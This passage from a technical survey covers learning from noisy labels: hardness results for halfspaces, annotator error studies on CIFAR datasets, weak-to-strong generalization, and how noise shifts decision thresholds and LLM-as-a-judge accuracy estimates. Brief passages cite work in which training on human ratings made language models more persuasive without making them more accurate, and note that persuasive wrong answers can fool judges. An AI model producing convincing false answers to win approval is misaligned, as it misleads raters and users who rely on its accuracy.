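Minimising the 0-1 loss directly would also solve the example, but can be extremely slow. Diochnos contrasts two families of rules for inputs with yes-or-no features. If the label depends only on how many features are present, the learner can take a separate majority vote for each count, so 50 features require 51 votes. If the label is 1 exactly when every feature in some unknown set is present, there are 2^50 possible sets, or about 10^15. Finding the set whose rule makes the fewest errors on noisy labels is computationally hard in general.

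Researchers have studied this problem most closely for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary, under Massart noise. The amount of data needed to learn halfspaces in this setting is well understood, but learning them efficiently is difficult. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) reports that until recently, no known efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error when each label had at most a 1% chance of being flipped. An algorithm from 2019 guarantees an error rate on recorded labels close to the highest flip rate.

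The error this algorithm guarantees can still be far from the best possible. Suppose some labels have a 10% chance of being flipped, but only 0.1% of all labels are wrong. The correct boundary then disagrees with 0.1% of the recorded labels, while the algorithm guarantees only a boundary that disagrees with at most about 10% of them. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) show that efficient algorithms cannot do much better in general. Their proof assumes that Learning with Errors, a problem that some encryption schemes rely on, is hard to solve.

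Efficient learning becomes possible if the inputs follow a known distribution. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) reports running times for normally distributed inputs with d features. If the boundary passes through the centre of the data, the running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, where ε is now the excess error allowed. For other boundaries, the best known running time is roughly d^(log(1/ε)), so each tenfold cut in ε multiplies the running time by a power of d. The paper cites a matching lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which use averages over the data instead of individual examples.

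Their own algorithm also tests whether the data fit these assumptions. It either rejects the data or returns a classifier with a certificate that its error on the recorded labels is close to the lowest possible for a halfspace. The certificate does not show that the noise preserved the true boundary. The test is also very slow when flip rates can reach 0.45. Even for boundaries through the centre, its running time is d raised to a power of roughly 1/(1 − 2ρmax)², which is 6.25 when ρmax is 0.3 and 100 when it is 0.45.

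The pattern of noise affects how much data efficient methods need and how fast they run. Mazumdar and colleagues consider a rare class that makes up about a fraction ε of the inputs. When the flip rate is constant, the best known efficient method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while d/ε would be enough with unlimited computing time, a hundredfold difference for ε = 1%. They close most of this gap by estimating the boundary's direction from a separate dataset, whose errors concentrate near the boundary, and then refining the estimate with the constant-noise labels.

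### Deep networks and pretrained features

A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones, so label noise can harm it much as it harms the classifier that copies its nearest neighbour. Zhu and colleagues confirm that a ResNet-50, a standard image network, loses accuracy steadily as label noise increases. A linear model trained directly on pixels is robust to noise but too simple to be accurate.

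Their alternative is the linear classifier from their CIFAR-10 experiment, which is trained on DINOv2 features and treats the noisy labels as correct. Label errors cannot damage the features, because DINOv2 was trained without those labels. They also tested it on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, where human annotators labelled the CIFAR training images. The table compares its test accuracy with that of four specialised methods for noisy labels.

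| Method | CIFAR-10N, combined labels | CIFAR-10N, one label per image | CIFAR-10N, worst labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.7% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| ILL | 96.4% | 96.1% | 93.6% | 68.1% |
| PLS | 96.1% | 95.9% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 83.2% |

The linear classifier is the most accurate in every column except the one for the worst labels, where ProMix leads by 0.6 points. DINOv2 learned its features from a large outside collection of images, so the comparison mostly reflects the quality of those features. But it also shows that a simple model on good features needs little special treatment for noise.

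About 40% of the worst labels are wrong, yet the linear classifier is only 3 percentage points less accurate when trained on them than on the combined labels. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the noise changes the most likely class for at most about 4% of images.

### Why exact noise correction fails

Forward correction is a standard way to use a known transition matrix. The network outputs probabilities for the true classes, the matrix converts them into probabilities for the recorded classes, and the log loss compares these with the recorded label. With unlimited data, the best possible output is the clean posterior. Feng and colleagues explain why training can fail to reach that posterior even when the matrix is exactly right.

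Most training images have only one label. Suppose there are two classes, the flip rate is 0.3, and an image is labelled 1. If the network gives class 1 a probability p, the predicted probability of the recorded label is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

This is highest at p = 1, so the loss on this image is lowest when the network gives the recorded label probability 1 of being correct. The uncorrected loss is also lowest at p = 1.

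The correction helps early in training. When the network's estimate p is 0.5, the correction pulls it towards 0.7, the probability that the label is correct given that estimate, whereas ordinary training pulls it towards 1. But the target rises with the estimate, to 0.84 at p = 0.7 and 0.92 at p = 0.84, so a network that can fit each image separately still ends up at 1. This matches the rise and fall in test accuracy that Feng and colleagues observed.

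Having several labels for each image removes the problem. If 6 out of 10 labels are 1, the corrected loss is lowest where 0.3 + 0.4p = 0.6, which gives p = 0.75, the correct conversion of a noisy posterior of 0.6. In experiments, going from 1 to 10 labels per image steadily raised forward correction's accuracy until it approached that of a method given only the correctly labelled examples.

With one label per image, limiting what the network can memorise also helps. Feng and colleagues combined forward correction with pretrained features and mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with evenly spread noise. (The noise level is the share of labels replaced at random. Some replacements are correct by chance, so 90% noise leaves about 19% of labels correct.)

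| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.8% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 42.7% |
| Forward correction | 86.8% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| Correction, mixup, fixed pretrained features | 88.1% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 82.5% |
| Correction, mixup, pretrained network trained further | 95.6% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 68.5% |
| DivideMix | 96.1% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 76.0% |

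Forward correction alone adds almost nothing. Fixed features are somewhat less accurate at low noise but hold up best at 90%, because a linear classifier has little capacity to memorise individual labels. But on Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors, fixed features reached only 61.9%, compared with 69.0% without correction and 72.2% when the pretrained network could keep learning.

Feng and colleagues compared linear classifiers on pretrained features with and without forward correction. The correction improved accuracy mainly at high noise levels, but it improved calibration substantially at all noise levels. Correction can raise accuracy only on inputs where the noise has changed the most likely class, while the probabilities need correcting for almost all inputs.

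## Do real annotators and weak supervisors stay below one half?

An average error rate is a poor guide to whether noisy labels lead to the right decisions, because the errors may fall mostly on a few inputs, as in the batch of X-rays with swapped buttons.

If the average flip rate r is below one half, the share of inputs with a flip rate of at least one half can be anywhere from zero to 2r. If r is above one half, that share is at least 2r − 1. An average of 40%, for example, allows any share from 0% to 80%. To narrow this range, we need error rates for individual inputs, or at least for small groups of similar ones.

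### The 4% estimate for CIFAR-10N

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created the CIFAR-10N labels for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* by paying online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each image, and about 18% of their labels were wrong. The "worst" labels are selected artificially from these: an image gets a wrong label if any of its three labels is wrong, and the correct label otherwise. This selection makes 40.21% of the worst labels wrong, although no group of workers had an error rate that high. If workers mislabel an image only 21% of the time, its worst label has about an even chance of being wrong, since 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51.

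Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the worst labels change the most likely class for at most about 4% of images. They base this on two linear classifiers trained on DINOv2 features, one with the original CIFAR-10 labels and the other with the worst labels. They used the classifiers' predicted probabilities in place of the clean and noisy posteriors. The 4% comes from the share of test images where the two classifiers choose different classes.

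The accuracies of the two classifiers limit how often they can disagree. One is right on about 99.3% of test images and the other on 95.7%, so they disagree on between 3.6% and 5.0%. The table shows the same calculation for the other labels.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Disagreement with the classifier trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
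| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 0.6% to 2.0% |
| Worst of three workers | 40.2% | 3.6% to 5.0% |

The estimate assumes that the classifiers' outputs are close to the true posteriors, but a linear classifier captures only broad trends. If workers always mislabel 30 odd-looking cats among thousands of ordinary ones, both classifiers will probably still call them cats, and the 4% will not include those errors. Conversely, chance variation in the training labels can make the classifiers disagree where the posteriors do not. The estimate also treats the original CIFAR-10 labels as the truth.

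The workers' labels allow a rough check without a classifier. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of images and were right on 59.79%, so they all gave the same wrong label on 0.48%, or about 240 images. If at least half of all workers would give an image the same wrong label, three randomly chosen workers would all do so at least one time in eight. The share of such images is therefore at most about 8 × 0.48%, or 3.8%. This estimate assumes that the workers erred independently, and it leaves out images whose most common label is wrong but makes up less than half of the labels.

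### Fifty labels per image

CIFAR-10H shows how much annotators disagree on individual images, because it has about 51 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, report that the annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of them. Unanimity can be this rare even when annotators make few errors. If every image had a flip rate of 2%, all 51 labels would be correct for 0.98⁵¹, or about 36%, of images.

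Most images have a clear majority class. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) counts 886 images with an entropy of at least 0.25, where entropy measures how evenly the labels spread over the classes. If no more than half of the annotators agree on any class, an image's entropy exceeds this threshold, so at least 91% of images have a majority class.

That class is usually the right one. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which compares ways of combining labels, finds that a simple majority vote over about 50 labels agrees very closely with the original CIFAR-10 labels. On the "Hardest" subset, which has fewer labels per image, the paper's detection scores imply that the majority was wrong for about 4% of images. Exceptions occur even with many labels, such as a picture of a deer in *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) that the annotators could not identify.

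Flip rates for the same kind of image can vary considerably between annotators. At a 2% flip rate, three workers would all label 94% of images correctly, but in CIFAR-10N all three were right on 60%. The CIFAR-10H annotators went through a training phase before labeling, while the CIFAR-10N workers earned three cents for every ten images, plus a bonus for volume.

Some tasks have no correct answer apart from the annotators' votes. In FER+, up to ten people judged the emotion in each face image, and they all agreed on 28.0% of the test images. Singh and Pakrashi use the majority vote as the correct label, as is usual for this dataset. The majority is then correct by definition, so FER+ shows how often people disagree but cannot test whether flip rates stay below one half.

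### Errors that gather in the same places

The evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that errors are scattered, but not evenly. When annotators disagree, their second choice is usually a similar class, such as horse for deer or dog for cat. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters by appearance and found that error patterns differed between clusters far more than chance would explain.

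They then measured how much this matters by generating synthetic labels with the same confusions between classes as the human labels, but with the errors spread at random within each class. A standard network trained on the worst labels was 9 percentage points less accurate with the human errors than with the synthetic ones. For the majority-of-three labels, the gap was about 4 points. Human errors are harder to learn from because many fall on images that look like another class, so a network can fit them as if they were a real pattern.

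*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* tests a more extreme case by controlling what makes an image hard to label. The researchers degraded CIFAR-10 images with blur, fog, random pixel noise and other corruptions at three levels of severity, then had four image classifiers label them. Depending on the corruption, between 8.3% and 75.0% of the labels were wrong. When 75% of the labels are wrong, at least half of the images must have a flip rate of one half or more.

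Under severe corruption, the wrong labels tend to concentrate in one class. With moderately strong pixel noise, 49.2% of labels were wrong, and the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points. Only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. In a set of 1,000 images with 100 frogs, about 320 would be labelled "frog", and about 243 of those would not be frogs.

An older benchmark, in which imperfect classifiers label undamaged images, has almost the same error rate (47.8%), but its wrong labels are much less concentrated in one class. Co-Teaching, a training method that sets aside examples that are hard to fit, reached 66% accuracy on the older benchmark and 45% with the pixel noise. The method relies on wrong labels being harder to fit than right ones, but they can be just as easy to fit when they concentrate in one class, as about half of them do with the pixel noise.

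However, these labellers were models, and the class they wrongly assign most often depends on the models chosen. Mild corruptions, such as light frost or a small change in brightness, produced the label distributions closest to those of CIFAR-10H. Severe corruptions are better evidence about automatic labelling when a camera fails than about ordinary human annotation.

### Questions that most people get wrong

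CIFAR-10 is also a favourable test for human annotators. Its classes are everyday things such as cats and ships. Its "true" labels come from people too, so a mistake that nearly everyone makes would count as correct.

When classes are less familiar, the most common label for a class can be wrong. In CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image with one of 100 classes, and 40.2% of the labels were wrong. Wei and colleagues found that for pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose one wrong class more often than the correct one. Some of the errors don't reflect a lack of knowledge. Many images of flatfish show a man holding the fish, and workers often chose "man", which is a reasonable description of the picture.

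Trained annotators can also share mistakes. Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The standard systems had stayed at 79% to 83% accuracy for a decade. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a leading language model to relabel the usual training texts, then retrained three of these systems without changing anything else. Their accuracy rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. The old systems had apparently learned some of the annotators' errors. But scattered errors also slow learning when data are limited, so the gain does not prove that the most common label was wrong for any type of sentence.

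Laypeople sometimes do little better than chance on a task even when the text contains enough information to do much better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, showed people two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs, while language models reached 80%. An accuracy of 60% could mean that annotators are right slightly more than half the time on every pair, or that they rely on stereotypes about what men and women write about and are consistently wrong whenever an author doesn't fit. The average is compatible with both, and allows up to 80% of pairs to have a flip rate of at least one half.

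The flip rate for common misconceptions is above one half almost by definition, because if most people believe a false claim, most people will label it true. TruthfulQA, a widely used set of test questions, focuses on such claims. It shows that these questions are easy to collect, but it doesn't measure how common they are among the questions people ordinarily ask.

A further difficulty is that training can make persuasive false answers more common. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite earlier work in which training on human ratings made language models more convincing without making them more accurate. Suppose raters approve of a typical correct answer 80% of the time, and one answer in 1,000 is false but is approved 90% of the time. The false answers barely affect the average error rate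 of the ratings. But a system that generates thousands of answers and keeps the one with the highest approval rate will usually keep a false one. Auditing ratings of ordinary answers before training would not reveal this problem.

### Models that always make the same mistake

Unlike a crowd, a fixed model that always picks its most probable class gives the same label to the same input every time. When such a model is the weak supervisor, its flip rate at any single input is either 0 or 1, so the one-half condition, taken literally, fails wherever the model is wrong.

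The error rate can still stay below one half among inputs that the student, the stronger model being trained, treats as similar. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and is wrong on 10% of them. If the errors are scattered among similar reviews, the labels for each type of review are mostly correct, and the student can learn the right rule. If the weak model instead takes every sarcastic review literally, the labels for sarcastic reviews are consistently wrong, and a student that can recognise sarcasm can learn that mistake as easily as any other pattern.

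Canavan and colleagues found errors of the second kind in methods that get labels from a language model without human supervision. When they asked a model to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Labels that follow political leaning are consistently wrong for true statements from one side and false statements from the other, though their overall accuracy may be close to 50%.

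### Do students copy the errors?

Research on this question largely goes back to a 2023 experiment. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The student outperformed its supervisor and closed a substantial part of the gap between the two levels, so it evidently had not copied all of the supervisor's errors.

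Several later theories attribute the gain to errors that the student fails to learn, either because it cannot represent them or because training stops early enough. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a bound of this type:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε),

where the misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that some analyses leave unexplained. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero, and the bound then promises no improvement.

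In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out which of the supervisor's errors the student inherits when the student is a linear model trained with squared error. In the simplest case, they split the supervisor's error into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they cannot. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. Its own error is the inherited part plus the error it would have even with perfect labels. They construct two cases in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

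We cannot tell from the supervisor's labels which case applies. In another of Li and Cai's examples, u, z and v are independent features that each equal 1 or −1, and the student can use only u and z. The supervisor outputs 2u + z + v, and the student learns 2u + z from it.

| True value | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

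The student is worse than the supervisor in the first row and better in the second, but both rows have the same inputs and supervisor outputs. Without some correct labels, nobody can tell whether the training helped.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study errors tied to particular groups of inputs. A typical case is a model that learns to recognise cows mostly from pictures of pastures and does badly on the minority of cows elsewhere. Let a be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, b its share of the unlabelled data on which the student learns, and t its share of the test data. If the student has unlimited labels from the supervisor, and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, their errors are proportional to

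supervisor: k + (t − a)² s, and student: 1 + (b − a)² s.

Here s measures how much the groups differ in the supervisor's representation, and k, which is at least 2, measures how complicated that representation is. If a and b are equal, the student always does better than the supervisor. With a = 0.4, b = 0.1, t = 0.5 and k = 2, the supervisor's error is 2 + 0.01s and the student's is 1 + 0.09s, so the student does worse once s exceeds 12.5, and more labels from the same supervisor do not help.

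Experiments with pretrained image models on four datasets followed the same pattern. One dataset, Waterbirds, pairs most birds with their usual background, so a model can be right most of the time by looking at the background. The student's advantage shrank as the minority's share in its data moved away from the share in the supervisor's data. Giving the student more balanced images reduced its advantage if the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data.

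Liu and colleagues undid part of the damage by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the labels less. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 21% in relative terms on Waterbirds, but by only 4% on BFFHQ, a set of face images in which age and gender are correlated. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a related remedy from Burns and colleagues, which adds a term to the loss to strengthen the student's confidence in its own predictions. Both remedies rely on the student's confident predictions being more accurate than the supervisor's labels, which is least likely where the student has already learned the supervisor's mistakes.

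## Which decisions go wrong when only the one-half boundary is known?

If label noise is class-symmetric with flip rates below one half, a hospital with enough labels can tell which patients are more likely than not to have pneumonia. But many decisions depend on a different probability threshold, and noisy labels aren't enough to make them. For example, a doctor may want a follow-up scan for anyone with more than a 10% chance of a serious disease, or may let software approve a result only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

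### How noise moves the other thresholds

Under class-symmetric noise, η̃ = f + (1 − 2f)η. For any fixed flip rate below one half, η̃ rises with η. So η is above a threshold t exactly when η̃ is above the value that η = t would produce:

η(x) > t exactly when η̃(x) > t + f(x)(1 − 2t).

Menon and colleagues prove this result. The right cut-off for the noisy posterior depends on the flip rate at every threshold t except 1/2, where the factor 1 − 2t that multiplies the flip rate is zero. The noisy labels are not enough to determine the flip rate.

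| Flip rate f | Noisy threshold for t = 0.1 | For t = 0.5 | For t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

If the flip rate is the same everywhere, one cut-off in the column is correct for all inputs, even if nobody knows which. If the rate varies, there may be no single cut-off that works. For example, one patient's X-ray might have η = 0.15 and f = 0.05, and another's might have η = 0.05 and f = 0.2. At t = 0.1, only the first patient needs a scan. But the noisy posteriors are 0.185 and 0.23, so any cut-off that selects the first patient also selects the second.

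Some decisions are still safe, because the clean posterior is on the same side of one half as the noisy one and at least as far from it. At t = 0.1, a scan is therefore the wrong decision when the noisy posterior is below 0.1 and the right one when it is 0.5 or more. Between 0.1 and 0.5, either decision could be right. An upper limit on the flip rate narrows this range. If f is at most 0.1 everywhere, the right decision is uncertain only for noisy posteriors between 0.10 and 0.18.

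### A screening example

Suppose a missed case is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. If η is the probability that a patient has the disease, scanning is worthwhile when 9η > 1 − η, which means η > 0.1. In general, the best threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case, so it is one half only when both mistakes are equally harmful.

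A clinic sees 10,000 patients, 9,000 with η = 0.02 and 1,000 with η = 0.3, so 180 + 300 = 480 are sick. With a flip rate of 0.1, the noisy posteriors are 0.116 and 0.34. The table compares three rules, counting a needless scan as 1 and a missed case as 9.

| Rule | Patients scanned | Needless scans | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan if η > 0.1 | 1,000 | 700 | 180 | 2,320 |
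| Scan if η̃ > 0.1 | 10,000 | 9,520 | 0 | 9,520 |
| Scan if η̃ > 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 480 | 4,320 |

The last rule matches the Bayes classifier, which noisy labels identify. It has the lowest error rate of the three, at 4.8%, but misses every sick patient. The middle rule scans everyone, because a flip rate of 0.1 keeps the noisy posterior at 0.1 or above even for patients who are certainly healthy.

Class-symmetric noise makes the direction of these mistakes predictable. Noisy posteriors are too close to one half, so a rule with a threshold below one half flags too many inputs but never misses one that the correct rule would flag. A rule with a threshold above one half flags too few. For example, software that approves results only when η̃ is above 0.9 never approves one whose true probability is 0.9 or less, but at a flip rate of 0.1 it approves nothing. In both cases each mistake is of the less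 serious kind, but many of them together can be expensive, as with the clinic's bill.

### When noise hides cases

The protection can fail when the flip rates differ by class. Menon and colleagues also give the noisy threshold for this case, which is (1 − ρ1 − ρ0)t + ρ0. Subtracting t gives the shift:

shift = ρ0(1 − t) − ρ1 t.

A clinic that uses the unshifted threshold scans too many patients when the shift is positive and too few when it is negative. At t = 0.1, the shift is negative when the annotators' miss rate is more than nine times their false-alarm rate.

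Such lopsided rates are plausible for a rare disease. Suppose annotators miss 30% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A group of 1,000 patients with η = 0.12 then has a noisy posterior of

0.7 × 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.88 ≈ 0.093.

This is below the 0.1 threshold, so the clinic scans nobody and misses 120 cases, at a cost of 1,080. Scanning the whole group would have cost 880. Both flip rates are well below one half, and the noisy labels correctly indicate that each patient is probably healthy.

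Automatic approval has the opposite weakness. If annotators wrongly approve 30% of bad results and reject 1% of good ones, a result with η = 0.88 has a noisy posterior of about 0.91. The software approves it, even though its 12% chance of being bad exceeds the 10% limit.

### Balanced error and the F-score

A classifier that always predicts "healthy" has a low error rate when disease is rare, so researchers often use measures that give the rare class more weight. One such measure, the balanced error, is the average of the share of true 1s that a classifier misses and the share of true 0s that it flags. If π is the overall share of true 1s, the rule that minimizes it flags an input when η/π > (1 − η)/(1 − π), which simplifies to η > π.

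This threshold survives constant flip rates, even unequal ones, as an earlier result cited by Menon and colleagues shows. The reason is that the noise changes π in the same way as it changes η:

π̃ = (1 − ρ1 − ρ0)π + ρ0.

An input with η above π therefore has η̃ above π̃, where π̃ is the share of recorded 1s. So class-dependent noise does not move the boundary at η = π, although it can move the one-half boundary.

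The reverse is true for class-symmetric noise that varies with the input. Suppose two equally large groups have η = 0.2 and η = 0.4, so that π = 0.3 and the best rule for balanced error flags only the second group. If annotators mislabel 40% of the first group and none of the second, the noisy posteriors are 0.44 and 0.40, and π̃ is 0.42. A learner that minimises balanced error on these labels flags only the first group, which gives a true balanced error of 62%, compared with 38% for the best rule.

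The F-score, or F1, combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are true 1s) with recall (the share of true 1s that the classifier flags). It can be written as

F1 = 2 × (true 1s flagged) / (inputs flagged + all true 1s).

Flagging one more input adds 2η on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 when η > F1/2. The best threshold is therefore half the best achievable F1 (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014, *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*). *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. Since F1 is at most 1, the threshold is at most one half, and it equals one half only for a perfect classifier.

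Noise changes both the posteriors and the best achievable F1. Suppose 1,000 patients fall into a high-risk group of 100 with η = 0.9, a medium-risk group of 200 with η = 0.3, and a low-risk group of 700 with η = 0. The table shows which groups a learner flags at three constant flip rates if it maximises F1 on the recorded labels.

| Flip rate | Groups flagged | F1 on recorded labels | F1 on true labels |
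|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | High and medium | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | All | 0.60 | 0.26 |

At a flip rate of 0.4, the labels are so noisy that the groups look almost alike, and the learner flags everyone. Lipton and colleagues show that this is the best policy for a classifier with no information. The F1 on recorded labels is still higher than at a flip rate of 0.2, because the false labels have made "sick" a common label.

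Zhang and Agarwal (2024), in *Multiclass Learning from Noisy Labels for Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, design algorithms that correct for class-dependent noise with constant rates. They prove that, as data accumulate, the algorithms' performance on true labels approaches the best possible for a broad class of measures, including a version of F1.

### Limits on one kind of error

A hospital might require software to label at most 5% of malignant tumours as benign and to raise as few false alarms as possible within that limit, instead of assigning a weight to each kind of error. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach to classification.

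Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) study class-dependent noise in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*. In one of their examples, adapted here to tumours, a test score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for malignant tumours and 2 for benign ones. The software clears any tumour that scores above a threshold. Of the tumours recorded as malignant, 15% are really benign, and of those recorded as benign, 15% are really malignant.

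| Threshold set using | Threshold | Malignant tumours cleared | Benign tumours not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.64 | 5.0% | 36% |
| Recorded labels | 2.52 | 0.6% | 70% |

Benign tumours mislabelled as malignant tend to score high, so at any threshold the software seems to clear more malignant tumours than it does. To bring the apparent rate down to the 5% limit, it has to raise the threshold until the true rate is far below 5%. This is safe, but the hospital investigates almost twice as many benign tumours as it needs to.

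If the hospital knew the noise levels, it could calculate the gap and lower the threshold. But Yao and colleagues find that estimated levels do not reliably keep the true error below the limit, even if the estimates are right on average. Such estimates are too high about half the time, and an estimate that is too high lowers the threshold too far. Their method therefore uses figures from experts that are sure to understate the noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that if these figures are very low, the method does little better than ignoring the noise.

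The error is not always on the safe side. If the flip rate varies with the input, even class-symmetric noise can make a rule look safer than it is. Suppose a clinic may miss at most 5% of sick patients, and scans one group but not the other:

| Group | Patients | Truly sick | Flip rate | Recorded as sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not scanned | 9,000 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Scanned | 1,000 | 200 | 0.4 | 440 |

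According to the recorded labels, the clinic misses 18 of 458 sick patients, or 3.9%. It actually misses 18 of 218, or 8.3%. The false labels in the scanned group inflate the number of cases the clinic appears to catch. The earlier guarantee does not prevent this, because it applies to a fixed threshold on the posterior, and here the clinic uses the noisy labels to choose the threshold.

### Knowing when to abstain

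A classifier can also pass difficult inputs to a person. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, with c below one half, the best policy is Chow's rule, which predicts 1 if η is above 1 − c, predicts 0 if η is below c, and abstains otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities. With c = 0.2, the classifier can predict 1 if it knows that η is above 0.8, without knowing whether η is 0.88 or 0.96. It needs only the boundaries at η = c and η = 1 − c, but class-symmetric noise moves both.

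With c = 0.2 and a flip rate of 0.25, the correct cut-offs for the noisy posterior are 0.35 and 0.65. A classifier that keeps the original cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 never answers, because this flip rate confines the noisy posterior to the range from 0.25 to 0.75. It abstains even on X-rays whose diagnosis is certain, incurring a loss of 0.2 each time when it could have answered with no loss. In general, class-symmetric noise makes such a classifier abstain too often, and if the flip rate is c or more at every input, it always abstains.

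Unequal flip rates can instead cause the classifier to make a prediction when it should abstain. If annotators miss 30% of pneumonia cases and raise no false alarms, an X-ray with η = 0.25 has a noisy posterior of 0.175. The classifier predicts "healthy" for such X-rays and is wrong a quarter of the time, so its average loss is 0.25, compared with 0.2 for abstaining.

### The error rate of the right classifier

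Even if we know the Bayes classifier, we cannot tell from noisy labels how often it is wrong. In the opening example, where η̃ was 0.7, the Bayes classifier disagrees with 30% of the noisy labels, but its true error rate is 0%, 10% or 30%, depending on whether η is 1, 0.9 or 0.7. Under class-symmetric noise, its error rate on noisy labels is only an upper limit on its true error rate.

With a known, constant flip rate ρ, rearranging the earlier relation between noisy and true error rates gives the answer:

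true error = (noisy error − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ).

A noisy error rate of 30% means a true error rate of 16.7% if ρ is 0.2, and 0% if ρ is 0.3.

When the flip rate varies, knowing its average is not enough, because it also matters whether the annotators and the classifier make mistakes on the same inputs. Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of the images in one half of a dataset and none in the other half, an average of 20%, and a classifier has a true error rate of 10%. The table shows what happens if the classifier's errors all fall in one half or are spread evenly.

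| Where the classifier errs | Noisy error | Formula's estimate with ρ = 0.2 | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on badly labelled images | 22% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Evenly across all images | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Only on well labelled images | 30% | 16.7% | 10% |

Difficult images tend to confuse both people and models, so the first row is probably the most realistic. In that case, the formula gives an error rate one-third of the classifier's true error rate.

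The same problem arises when a language model acts as a judge and marks another model's answers as right or wrong. If the judge rejects a share ρ1 of correct answers and accepts a share ρ0 of wrong ones, and p is the share that it accepts, then

true accuracy = (p − ρ0) / (1 − ρ1 − ρ0).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates accuracies below 75% and understates those above. A model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a 40-point improvement looks like a 24-point one.

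The correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), as it is when the judge is poor. For a judge that is right 55% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, the denominator is 0.1, so a 1-point error in p becomes a 10-point error in the estimated accuracy.

The accuracy estimate also depends on the judge's error rates staying the same from one model to another. Suppose the judge from the earlier example accepts 50% of a new model's wrong answers because they are more persuasive. If the new model is right half the time, the judge accepts 70% of its answers, and the formula with the old rates gives an accuracy of 67% instead of 50%. Adding more judges does not necessarily reveal the rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* notes that language models share training data and methods, so they may share mistakes.

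### Calibrated to the annotators

A loss is called proper if its average is lowest when the model outputs the true probability of the label. The log loss is one example. In noisy data, that label is the recorded one, so better training brings the model's predictions closer to what an annotator would write.

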